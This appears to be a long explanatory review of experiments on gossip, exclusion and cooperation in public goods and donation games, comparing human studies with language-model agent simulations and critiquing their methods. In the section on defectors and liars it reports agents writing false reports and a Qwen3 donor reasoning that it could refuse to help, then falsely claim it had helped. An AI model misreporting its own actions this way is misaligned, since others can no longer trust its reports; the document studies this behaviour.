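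Groups that could chat reached 92 percent efficiency, compared with 83 percent for groups that could exclude people and 59 percent for groups that could do neither. In 11 of the 12 groups with chat, everyone contributed everything in the first round. Groups with exclusion took a few rounds to reach high contributions, but by rounds eight and nine they contributed about as much as groups with chat. Contributions dropped sharply in round ten in both.

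The players then learned that they would play another ten rounds without chat or exclusion. Groups that had been able to talk still contributed more than groups that had been able to exclude, although the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.09). Half of the former chat groups kept contributing the full amount for at least eight of the ten rounds. People who have talked may keep to an agreement without further chat or enforcement, whereas the threat of exclusion only works while players can still exclude each other.

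Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002) similarly found that communication raised contributions more than fines did, and that only communication significantly raised earnings after accounting for the cost of fines.

Earlier experiments already gave good reason to expect that discussion would raise contributions, so a new experiment that confirmed the agents' prediction would be only weak evidence that the agents are a good model of people. The size of the effect would be a harder test. With discussion, gossip and a vote all available, the agents gave 64 percent of their points, less than the 71 percent that people gave in 2014 without discussion. Judging by Sheremeta and colleagues' results, people who could do all three might well give considerably more than the agents did.

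Neither the simulation nor the 2011 experiment shows whether exclusion still adds anything once people can talk. The simulation had no condition with discussion but without the vote, and the human players never had both. An experiment with all four combinations of discussion and the vote would show whether their effects add up or whether one makes the other unnecessary.

### Has anyone repeated the simulation?

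In the version of their study published in the 2025 proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference, Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the decline in the gossip game. They also acknowledge that writing the prompts by hand gave them freedom that may limit how well the results generalise. They say the most immediate way to strengthen the work is to test their predictions on people.

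Nobody seems to have published such a test since, or to have rerun the gossip and ostracism games with another model. The choice of model could matter a great deal, because contributions in the plain game differ widely between models. Bin Tareaf graded findings from 9,115 simulation runs with twelve smaller models by how well the findings held up, and judged none solid enough to transfer to new settings. None of those runs included gossip or exclusion.

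The most relevant later study is *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026), by Na, Zhu and colleagues, including Logan Cross. It tested which descriptions of people make simulated players behave more like real ones. The researchers used a language model to score 3,691 people on up to 30 traits, such as how well they understood the rules, based on their records from earlier public goods games. They then gave simulated players some or all of these scores, had them play games with different rules, and compared the outcomes with 250 games that other people had played under the new rules.

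A score measures how closely group earnings in the simulations matched those in the human games. A score of 0 is the match expected from players who contribute at random, and 100 is roughly the match between two samples of real people.

| Description given to simulated players | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| Three general-purpose sets of personalities | −8.7, −1.5 and 18.6 |
| One trait: giving less after others behave badly | 65.5 |
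| That trait and understanding of the rules | 59.0 |
| All available traits | 62.5 |

The general-purpose personalities, which are closer to the characters Claude wrote for the 2025 study, helped little or not at all. A single trait from real play helped a great deal, though its score is uncertain (95 percent interval, 38 to 68). This trait is close to conditional cooperation and measures how sharply a person cuts contributions after others free-ride or cause other trouble. Adding more traits brought no clear improvement.

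Na and colleagues also found that descriptions from one type of game could make predictions about another type worse than they were with no description. The social architecture also transferred poorly from the punishment experiment to the public goods game, where it missed half of the effects.

Their games allowed messages, rewards and fines, but not notes to future partners or votes to exclude players, so they didn't repeat the 2025 simulation. They do suggest that researchers could fix the social agents by giving each one a real person's tendency to withdraw after meeting free-riders, instead of telling every agent to be selfish. If discouragement explains why people's contributions fell in the gossip game, such agents might reproduce the one effect that the strategic agents didn't.

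## What does a match between agents and human averages show?

A match in averages is fairly weak evidence that simulated players behave like people. Cross and colleagues' best agents came within a point of the human total in the gossip game, but they differed from one another far less than people do. Some of the agents' success may also come from the wording of the prompts, or from published experiments in GPT-4o's training data.

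### Agents that play too much alike

The standard deviation measures how far individual players typically are from the average. These are the standard deviations of the six-round totals, out of 60 points:

| | Basic | Gossip | Gossip with ostracism |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.28 | 16.54 | 14.79 |
| Social + strategy | 6.45 | 4.33 | 6.64 |
| Social | 12.40 | 10.15 | 8.22 |
| Personality only | 17.64 | 16.12 | 11.35 |

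The agents with the strategy prompt matched five of the six human effects, but their contributions varied less than half as much as people's in every game, and only about a quarter as much in the gossip game. If total contributions in the gossip game followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of these agents contributed between 26 and 35 points, while about two-thirds of people contributed between 13 and 46. The agents with only a personality matched the fewest effects but varied about as much as people in two of the games, so the strategy prompt improved the averages but also removed much of the variation.

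A narrow spread makes a difference between two averages look bigger. Researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, which gives an effect size called Cohen's d. The published figures imply these values:

| | Points, people | Points, strategic agents | d, people | d, strategic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added by gossip | 12.25 | 17.85 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Added by the vote | 13.10 | 5.37 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
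| Added by both | 25.35 | 23.22 | 1.63 | 3.55 |

The vote added less than half as many points among the agents as among people, but its effect size is larger because the agents varied less. If they had varied as much as people, the effect size would be only 0.34, and a correlation of about 0.015 between agents in the same run would be enough to make the effect non-significant. With the agents' actual spread, it would take a correlation of 0.26.

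The punishment experiment has the same problem. People sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers, and the social agents sent them 9 points more. Yet the effect size (d) is larger for the agents, at about 0.6 compared with 0.4 for people.

Spread also matters because gossip and exclusion depend on differences between players. If everyone in a group gives about 5 points, there is hardly a free-rider to warn others about or vote out. Whatever the shape of the distribution, a standard deviation of 4.33 means that at most five of the 120 strategic agents can have contributed 10 points or fewer over the whole gossip game. Among people, 21 of 216 contributed nothing in the first round alone.

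Simulated participants often lack variety. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 points. Both get what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 more. Language models almost always asked for 19 or 20, while people chose many different numbers, with a median of 17. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" problem. Teo found that making a model's answers more random only widens the spread around a single typical choice and doesn't produce distinct types of player.

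### The right direction is a low bar

The scorecard only required an effect to be significant and in the right direction. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, consider this a coarse test. They cite a comparison by Cui and colleagues covering 156 published studies, in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures held for the same model, a significant effect among its agents would be almost no evidence that people show one too.

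All six effects on the scorecard were significant in people, so the scorecard couldn't test whether the agents also respond to changes that don't affect people's behavior, such as giving the players new code letters.

Errors that are small on average can also distort a comparison if they differ between conditions. Hullman and colleagues give an example in which a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, but an analysis using its labels was off by about 30 percent. The strategic agents' total was 5 points too low in the basic game, 0.6 too high in the gossip game and 7.1 too low in the ostracism game. The estimated effect of adding the vote to the gossip game was therefore 7.7 points too low, even though the gossip total was nearly perfect.

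### How much did the prompts supply?

In the strategy prompt, the researchers told agents to be selfish and asked whether they should be "more or less cooperative as the rounds progress given the condition" they were in. This drew the agents' attention to exactly what the researchers later scored, which was differences between conditions and trends over rounds, but it didn't give them the answers.

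The researchers also instructed the agents to learn from the most successful players. In the basic game those are the free-riders, so copying them makes contributions fall. Burton-Chellew and Guérin believe similar learning explains much of the decline in people's contributions. But because the agents were instructed to learn this way, the fall in their contributions can't show whether people's contributions fall for the same reason.

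The prompt doesn't explain the whole result, though. It never mentions notes or votes, so something else, such as the rules or what happened during play, must have raised the agents' contributions in those games. The social agents, too, were asked how other players' strategies might change over the rounds in their condition, but their contributions in the basic game didn't fall significantly, so mentioning rounds and conditions is evidently not enough to cause a decline.

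Telling agents to care about their earnings can also be reasonably defended, since people played for money and the instruction may stand in for the payment. But the instruction tells agents to be selfish, which paying people does not do. Testing each part of the prompt separately would show which part the result depends on.

Cross and colleagues point out that agents given a strategy question also reproduced the main findings of the punishment experiment. The agents sent punishers 8 percentage points more than non-punishers (16 in people), and punishers returned 14 points more than non-punishers (8 in people). This is some evidence that the question works in more than one setting. However, the strategy prompt in the punishment experiment was a single line about the best strategy "for reward", which mentioned neither selfishness nor changes over the rounds. For the public goods game, the researchers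 also added a second question about other players' minds. The check therefore supports asking about strategy in general, but not the particular prompt that produced five matches out of six.

They also used the same human results to choose the best set of prompts and then to judge it. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, shows how misleading this can be. Cummins simulated the answers of 85 people to two questionnaires in 252 ways, varying the model, the randomness of its answers, the personal details in the prompt and how the questions were grouped. The correlation between the questionnaires was 0.26 in people but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations.

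Cummins then split the people into two halves and picked the simulation that best matched the first half. Its correlation was within 0.003 of the human correlation in that half, but off by 0.38 in the second. In a larger survey of 500 people, the best simulation still matched people well in the second half. The small sample probably explains part of the gap, since correlations in two halves of the same 85 people typically differed by about 0.24. Cummins warns that these results come from surveys and may not carry over to simulations of interacting agents. Still, Cross and colleagues could have written their prompts using the basic and gossip games, and kept the ostracism game to test them.

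### Did GPT-4o already know the results?

The 2014 article appeared a decade before GPT-4o, so the model's training data very likely included the article or summaries of it, along with many other studies of public goods games. An agent might therefore reproduce the findings by recalling them. Cross and colleagues don't report a test for this, and such tests are rare. According to Hullman and colleagues, only one of 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed compared a model with people on new material.

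The prompts repeatedly name the "public goods game", which makes it easier to recall that contributions usually fall, as any textbook account of the game says. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) adds that models may recognise an experiment and change their answers in response. For the same reason, experimenters usually try to keep human participants from guessing a study's purpose.

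But GPT-4o wasn't simply reproducing the 2014 results. If it had been, the social agents' contributions would presumably have fallen in the gossip game instead of rising. This doesn't rule out recall altogether, because the strategy prompt might have brought out knowledge that the other prompts didn't.

One way to test whether a model recalls a study is to ask it for the results. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), which had language models reanalyse published data, also gave a model only a paper's reference and main claim and asked for the effect size. It flagged a study if the answer was within 0.05 of the published Cohen's d, and reports that its findings were largely robust. The same question would be easy to ask about the 2014 experiment, but the test should cover more than the numbers, because a model that recalled none of the three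 totals might still recall their order, which is all that three of the six effects require.

Researchers can also compare experiments from before and after a model's training data end. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) did so in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, using GPT-4 to simulate responses to 70 US survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the time the training data ended. At least in surveys, then, the model doesn't need to have seen a particular result to predict it. However, it systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

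Neither method shows whether the agents in a game are responding to its incentives or repeating a familiar pattern from such games. Researchers could test this by changing the rules so that the familiar pattern no longer fits the incentives. If the multiplier for four players were 5 instead of 2, each contributed point would return 1.25 to its owner, and even a selfish player should contribute everything. Agents whose contributions still fell would be repeating the pattern, as some models may have done in Bin Tareaf's altered prisoner's dilemma.

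### What happened between the averages?

Feinberg and colleagues could trace the steps from gossip to cooperation because they analysed people's notes, exclusions and later contributions. Cross and colleagues don't report how often the agents gossiped or excluded each other, or what they did after being excluded.

Without these figures, we can't tell why the averages are similar. The agents might have written accurate notes, voted against the right players and responded to being voted out. Or they might have hardly used gossip or exclusion, and contributed more just because the instructions mentioned them. Delivering the notes to the wrong groups would help distinguish these explanations. If contributions stayed the same, the content of the notes wouldn't be affecting them.

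Counting notes and votes is safer than asking the agents for their reasons. Hullman and colleagues cite research showing that a model's explanation can leave out the parts of a prompt that changed its answer. Cross and colleagues have released their code, so somebody else could do the counting.

A simulation could separate the effect of exclusion from regression to the mean, which the 2014 experiment can't do. Researchers can save the simulated game just before a vote and continue it many times, sometimes excluding a particular agent and sometimes not. The average difference in that agent's later behavior would be the effect of exclusion on it. Researchers would still need an experiment with people to learn whether they respond in the same way.

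### Money and hurt feelings

The agents earned no money for their points, and exclusion didn't cause them the pain it causes people. Feinberg and colleagues cite research in which social exclusion produced brain responses similar to those of physical pain. They expected both the pain of exclusion and the lost earnings to discourage free-riding.

Some explanations for human cooperation can also apply to simulated agents. An agent told to maximise its earnings can weigh the gain from free-riding against the risk of exclusion, whether or not the points have real value. It can also contribute because it predicts that others will.

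Feelings probably matter more when people contribute less after reading about a free-rider, or pay to warn others about one. That may be why the strategic agents didn't reproduce the decline in the gossip game. The emotion prompt didn't help, so getting GPT-4o to describe a feeling apparently doesn't make it behave like a person who has that feeling.

An experiment could separate money from hurt feelings by paying excluded players as much as they could have earned by playing. A player who cared only about money would then have no reason to avoid exclusion, but one who disliked rejection still would. Agents might also contribute in this version, because their training data contain many descriptions of people who fear rejection. Such agents could be good enough for predicting what people do, but their behavior wouldn't explain much about why people do it. The economist Steve Bickley makes a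 similar distinction between predicting people's responses and understanding them.

Choices involving real money seem hard to simulate. In 2026, Park, Zou and colleagues heavily revised a 2024 study, now called *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, surveyed them, and had them play five economic games for money, including a public goods game. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers and choices.

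| | With demographic details | With interview and surveys | Same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers predicted correctly | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Average error in economic games | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The extra information greatly improved predictions of survey answers but didn't help with the games, where the simulated people stayed closer than real people to the choices that maximise earnings. This casts doubt on Cross and colleagues' suggestion that interviews could make their agents more like individual people. Na and colleagues' results suggest that a person's record in earlier games may be more useful.

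It also suggests that prompts need adjusting for each model. GPT-4o agents behaved most like people when told to be selfish. If a newer model already puts too much weight on earnings, the same instruction could make its agents behave less like people.

### The dispute over simulated subjects

Anthis and colleagues argue that simulated participants could make research cheaper, let researchers try out interventions before testing them on people, and help answer questions that are hard to study with experiments. They acknowledge five problems: too little diversity, bias in how models portray particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers produced by processes unlike human ones, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. But they consider all five solvable, and already recommend cautious use in pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding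 false positives.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, have since trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and its predictions for new studies came 36 percent closer to the distribution of people's answers. Park and colleagues measured eight common distortions, including too little variation and inflated effects. Combining interviews with surveys roughly halved seven of them, but not the excessive rationality in economic games.

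Critics doubt that matching human averages is enough for agents to replace people. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilds published experiments from start to finish and reports that current agents fall short of human behaviour in specific ways. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, conclude that simulated responses sometimes come close to people's but are an unreliable replacement. Hullman and colleagues argue that a good match in one setting can't guarantee a match in another, however carefully researchers tune the prompts.

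The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hullman and colleagues also accept simulations as a way to choose which experiments to run, and Anthis and colleagues don't claim that simulations can replace human participants today. The gossip simulation was useful as a pilot study because it took few resources to produce a testable prediction about discussion, but it is much weaker as evidence about people.

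Most of the encouraging results come from surveys, where each simulated person answers alone. In a repeated game, players respond to one another, so errors can build up. Suppose people give 1 token plus 0.43 of the others' average, as in Fischbacher and Gächter's data, and agents follow the same rule but always add 1 token to the result. The agents' contributions eventually settle about 1.75 tokens higher than people's, because each agent also responds to the extra tokens from the others.

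### What would a stronger test include?

Researchers could start with a set of new games instead of a famous experiment. For example, they could create 18 games by varying how long exclusion lasts (one, two or three rounds), what excluded players receive (nothing, half their endowment or all of it), and what voters see (notes or an official record). They would use some of the games to write the prompts, then publish predictions for the rest before running those with people. They could also include a few changes that shouldn't affect people, to test whether the agents overreact.

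Manning and Horton did something similar with other games. Marginal Revolution's *Pathbreaking paper on AI simulations of human behavior* (2025) reports that they built agents from human data on a small set of games and preregistered tests on a random sample of 1,500 other games. On average, the agents predicted people's choices better than both game theory and agents built without that data.

Besides averages, the comparison should cover how many players contribute nothing or everything, how often players write notes, whom they exclude, and what excluded players do when they return. It should also include simpler methods, because there is little point in simulating 24 players if experts, or GPT-4o when asked once for the likely result, predict contributions just as well. Using several models and rewording the prompts would show how much the predictions depend on those choices, provided the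 researchers report every version they tried.

Simulations can also supplement human data. In the method that Hullman and colleagues favour, researchers measure the model's average error on a sample of real people and use it to correct a larger set of simulated answers. The correction makes estimates more precise only if the simulated answers track the real ones well enough. The characters in the gossip simulation were invented, so none corresponds to a particular participant. Agents based on real players could track them well enough, although researchers would have to treat each session as one observation because its players influence each other.

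None of this would be very expensive. At the rates Feinberg and colleagues paid, a session with 24 people costs roughly $170 to $410 in payments and can include three games.

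## Do gossip and exclusion sustain cooperation among artificial agents themselves?

Gossip can sustain cooperation among artificial agents if they expect the game to continue and can use what they hear to target individual agents. Most of the evidence comes from two-player games, in which refusing to help a known defector hurts nobody else. In one large set of group experiments, agents copied a teammate's cheating even after a reviewer had rejected it.

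Cross and colleagues' simulation is direct evidence that gossip and exclusion raised contributions among their GPT-4o agents, though it covers only one model and one set of prompts. It is weak evidence about people, but this question doesn't depend on whether the agents resemble people.

### Agents that follow fixed rules

The simplest artificial agents each follow a fixed rule, and the rules that earn the most spread through the population. In *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014) simulated 100 agents that each either always contributed to a public good or never did. The computer repeatedly sorted them into groups of about five candidates, who could play one round together. Each agent had access to every other agent's record. After ten rounds, agents copied one another, favouring the highest earners. Each simulation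 started with only free-riders.

When candidates could decide whether to join a group but the group could not reject them, contributing never spread, because free-riders like to join contributors. Contributing did spread when groups could reject candidates with poor records and a candidate had to satisfy either every member or the members' average standard, but not when one member's approval was enough.

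*Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (Giardini and Vilone, 2016) dropped the assumption that everyone knows everyone's record. Its agents learned about each other from experience and gossip, and the permanent members of each group chose the rest. Contributors didn't survive when there was too little gossip, even though groups could choose members. In groups of four, they also didn't survive, even with plenty of gossip, if all the members were permanent and so none were chosen.

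In other simulations, listeners misheard some of the gossip. Mistaking a free-rider for a contributor did more damage than the reverse. In groups of four, contributors survived until listeners misheard almost half of the good reports as bad. Errors in both directions did the most harm. The two kinds of error should weaken a selfish player's incentive to contribute equally, because each narrows the gap between how others treat contributors and free-riders. But a free-rider who gets in by mistake also takes from everyone in the group, which may explain the difference.

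Giardini and Vilone's agents made only random errors and never lied to harm a rival. None of these agents could start contributing in order to protect its reputation, as a language-model agent can.

### Public messages in a donation game

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether selfish language-model agents would help each other if they could gossip. In each round of their main game, one agent was a donor and another a recipient. The donor could give up 1 point so that the recipient gained 5, or keep the point. Agents alternated between the two roles, but no two met twice, so a recipient could never return the favour.

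With gossip, the recipient then wrote a message about the donor in one of five set tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. The messages stayed in a public log, which donors could consult before deciding whether to help. The prompt described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and gave it the goal of maximising its own long-term earnings.

The incentives depend on how much agents value the future. Let c be the cost of helping and b the benefit to the recipient. The discount factor, γ, is the value today of one point received a turn later. Suppose that everyone helps agents with a clean record and refuses those who have wrongly refused others. A donor who helps pays c now and receives b on its next turn, so the two turns together are worth γb − c. The same two turns then repeat, each time discounted by another γ², and the total is

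value of helping = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

A donor who refuses pays nothing, but nobody helps it later, so it gets 0. Helping therefore pays if γb is at least c, or

γ ≥ c/b

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the threshold is 0.2. In the main experiments γ was 0.99, so each pair of turns was worth almost 4 points.

Without gossip, future donors can't know who refused, so refusing carries no penalty. Gossip doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last, because cooperation then fails in that round and, in turn, in each earlier one. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's players could avoid this problem because exclusion lowered their payoffs even in a round when nobody cooperated. In the donation game, a last-round donor refuses everyone anyway, so a bad record brings no extra penalty.

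The proof by Zhu and colleagues has a gap. In the strategy they describe, recipients report every refusal, including a refusal to help a known defector. A donor who punishes a defector then gets a bad record too, and would be better off helping. The result holds if refusing a known defector doesn't count against the donor and if defectors can regain a good record by helping someone. Agents can apply this rule because the public log contains reports about both the donor and the recipient.

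Even then, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because if everyone ignores the messages and always refuses to help, no single agent can gain by helping. Recipients also have no financial reason to tell the truth, since a message about a donor doesn't affect how others treat the recipient who wrote it. The theory shows that gossip can support cooperation, but only an experiment can show whether language models will cooperate.

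### What eight models did

Zhu and colleagues ran each version five times with nine copies of a model. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so each pair met once in 36 rounds and each agent was a donor four times. In the "endless" version, the experimenters also stopped after 36 rounds, but the prompt said that the game would continue indefinitely. These are the shares of turns on which donors helped:

| | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Known end, gossip |
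|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models when the game seemed endless, from an average of about 6 percent to 86 percent. When the game had a known end, six of the eight models almost never cooperated, as theory predicts for selfish players.

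The averages for Qwen3 and Gemini are uncertain. Their standard errors are close to the largest that five runs can produce, so agents helped almost all the time in some runs and hardly at all in others. This is the pattern to expect from a game with two stable outcomes, where a few early refusals may decide which one the group reaches.

Changing the discount factor is a sharper test of whether agents respond to incentives. Even with gossip, helping loses money at 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.2, but is profitable at 0.5. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner helped 0 percent of the time at 0.1 and 80 percent at 0.5, and o4-mini went from 1 to 97 percent. GPT-4o Mini helped every time at both values. LLaMA 4 Maverick helped less when helping was profitable, falling from 24 percent at 0.1 to 1 percent at 0.5.

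The same high cooperation rate can have different causes. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini seem to weigh the value of a good reputation, while GPT-4o Mini helps when others can talk about it, whether or not helping increases its payoff. Cross and colleagues' GPT-4o agents behaved similarly when they gave half their points in a game where nobody could exclude them.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found free-riding in reasoning models, but Zhu and colleagues argue that such models aren't inherently uncooperative and cooperate when their incentives favour it. The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini support this, but they don't show that reasoning is needed for cooperation. DeepSeek-V3.1 helped 94 percent of the time with its reasoning mode off, nearly as often as with it on. But in a second game, in which both partners decided at once whether to help each other, it cooperated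 100 percent of the time with reasoning and 68 percent without.

The researchers gave the agents some guidance in the prompts. They told donors that the recipient's message would be permanent and visible to all future agents, and told recipients that it might affect how others treated the donor. They also explained how to look for an equilibrium. When they removed that explanation, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini still helped every time. The ranking of the other models changed, as Kimi-K2's rate of helping fell from 73 to 46 percent, LLaMA's fell from 94 to 58, and Gemini's rose from 60 to 91.

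### Defectors and liars

Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never helped anybody, to see how the others would handle an exploiter. The others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. But this agent also never wrote messages, so donors who refused it didn't risk a bad report. The test therefore didn't involve the problem in the proof, that punishing a defector can damage the punisher's own reputation.

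In a second, harder test, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars, because they checked reports against one another and against their own experience. The lies may still have made the ordinary agents help each other less.

Agents sometimes wrote false messages without being told to. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused to. A Qwen3 agent accused a donor of defecting when the donor had just helped, and advised everyone to stop helping that donor. People often lie to punish bad behaviour or to harm a rival, but these agents had nothing obvious to gain.

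The most damaging change was to let donors report on themselves:

| | Helped, recipient reports only | Helped, donors report too | Donors' honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% |
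| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% |

LLaMA's donors were honest exactly as often as they helped, which suggests they always claimed to have helped. One Qwen3 donor reasoned that because nobody had a history in the first round, it could refuse to help, say that it had helped, and leave later agents unsure whom to believe. Cooperation collapsed even though the recipients could still report the truth.

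Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip promotes cooperation for most models even when donors can lie about themselves. The results support this for five of the eight models, but for the other three, letting donors lie removed most or all of the benefit. An organiser who wants agents to build reputations should probably let only the affected party write reviews, at least with models like these.

### Do the words matter?

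In another test, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1. If the prompt didn't say what the digits meant, donors helped 43 percent of the time on average across the eight models. If it said that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, they helped 77 percent of the time. With full messages, they helped 86 percent of the time.

Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what the signals meant. The rate for o4-mini fell from 98 to 20 percent when the digits were unexplained, but was 99 percent when they were explained. One of its donors wrote that a signal without an agreed meaning couldn't enforce anything, so helping wasn't worthwhile, which is correct reasoning for a selfish agent. Language solves this problem because praise and criticism already have a meaning shared by all the models.

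Zhu and colleagues also conclude that explained digits can't fully replace messages. Four of the models cooperated less with the digits, by between 13 and 33 percentage points. But those four had the most variable results, with standard errors of up to 24 points, and the other four cooperated about as much or slightly more. More runs would be needed to show that words add something beyond a clear signal.

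There is good reason to expect written reports to sustain cooperation better than numeric scores. A written report can distinguish a donor who was greedy from one who refused to reward a known defector, whereas both would receive a 0. This difference should matter most in groups with persistent defectors who also write reports, but the researchers tested the scores in groups without such defectors.

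### Two players are easier than four

These results all come from a two-player donation game. A donor who refuses to help saves 1 point and deprives the recipient of 5, and nobody else loses anything. The game therefore has a kind of exclusion built in, because any donor can shut out a defector without asking the rest of the group. In a public goods game, withholding a contribution hurts the other partners as well as the defector.

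For that reason, the results don't show that gossip alone would keep language models contributing to a public good. They are closer to a test of gossip combined with ostracism, except that a single agent decides whom to exclude instead of a majority.

Many real exchanges, such as sales, have two sides. Zhu and colleagues simulated a market in which buyers reviewed sellers and could refuse to buy. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 percent, and the share of purchases that were expensive customised products from 8 to 95 percent. With GPT-4o Mini, reviews did not raise average earnings.

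*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models cooperate more with partners described as cooperative. It adds little about groups, because each model played against one scripted partner and the experimenters supplied the partner's reputation.

### Agents that learn to care about reputation

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, studied groups, but with agents that learn by trial and error instead of using a language model. In each round of their first game, the computer divided 15 agents into three tables of five. Each agent chose whether to cooperate with its whole table, so it couldn't single out a defector.

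This is a public goods game, although Wu and Silva call it a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and each of the four others gains half a point, which is the same result as contributing 1.5 points to a five-player fund with a marginal return of one third.

Agents formed opinions of each other on a scale from −1 to 1. They approved of anyone who cooperated and, if they had cooperated themselves, disapproved of anyone who defected. They then gossiped by averaging their opinions with those of agents within a certain distance, the broadcast radius. If one of five neighbours has an opinion of −1 about someone and the other four have no opinion (0), all five end up at −0.2, so the disapproval spreads but becomes weaker.

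Agents learned to defect without reputations but cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds with them, whether opinions reached only nearby agents or the whole population.

But other agents' reactions may have contributed little to this cooperation, because Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation directly to its reward. An agent among cooperators therefore gets a higher reward by cooperating, even if nobody treats defectors differently. Always cooperating earns it 2 points per round plus a reputation close to 1, for a total of about 3, while always defecting earns it 3 points plus a reputation close to −1, for a total of about 2.

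The experiment shows that agents can learn to seek approval when approval is part of their reward. Every version of this game with reputations also had gossip, so the experiment can't isolate what gossip adds to reputations.

The second game, Harvest, includes a version with reputations but no gossip. Ten agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly when few other apples are left nearby and not at all when none are. An agent can also hit another with a beam that removes it from the game for a while. This is a form of exclusion that a single agent imposes on another.

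Agents lost reputation for taking one of the last two apples in view or for removing an agent in good standing. They could remove an agent with a bad reputation without penalty. Agents with reputations collected more than 110 apples each per episode. Agents without reputations reached about 67 early in training, then fell to about 50 as they learned to strip the trees.

The version without gossip also passed 110, so most of the gain came from the reputation system. As in the first game, the researchers built that system into the reward. An apple gave an agent 1 point once, while a perfect reputation gave it 1 point at every step, so agents had a strong reason to leave the last apples alone even if nobody would punish them for taking one.

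Still, the more widely gossip spread, the more apples agents collected, the longer the supply lasted, and the more accurately they aimed the beam at agents with bad reputations. But sharing opinions with everyone made earnings less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that the whole population targeted an agent with a bad reputation, leaving it little chance to recover. Local gossip kept most of the benefits without this drawback.

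Players in the 2014 experiment were largely safe from that danger because a bad reputation soon lapsed, but a bad reputation would last in a permanent public log like the donation game's. The researchers also assumed that agents always share their real opinions, so the advantage of wide gossip might disappear if some agents lied.

### When agents already know each other

Gossip adds less when agents can learn from their own encounters. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had 20 GPT-4o Mini agents meet in pairs. After each meeting, an agent could update its written opinion of the other, gossip about it, and decide whether to stay in contact. The researchers then switched off the opinions, the gossip or both. These are the cooperation rates in the last five rounds:

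| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving scheme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Opinions only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The energy-saving scheme is the closest of the three games to a public good, because everyone benefits when others take part but taking part is inconvenient. Gossip raised participation in the scheme by only 4 percentage points among agents that already kept opinions of each other. About 90 percent of this gossip was positive, so agents received few warnings. In the other two games, cooperation was already so high that gossip could raise it only a little.

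Agents in the "gossip only" version heard about others but kept no record of whom to trust, which made the gossip hard to act on. The figures for that version therefore don't show that gossip is useless by itself. Ren and colleagues also told some agents at the start to care about the group, so their results provide weaker evidence than the donation game about whether purely selfish agents will cooperate.

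The model's baseline cooperation rate also varies widely between experiments. Without opinions or gossip, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 9 percent of the time in this prisoner's dilemma. In the two-sided game that Zhu and colleagues ran with similar payoffs, its cooperation rate without gossip was 91 percent, which left little room for gossip to increase it. The prompts and rules differed in many ways, and any of them could have caused the gap.

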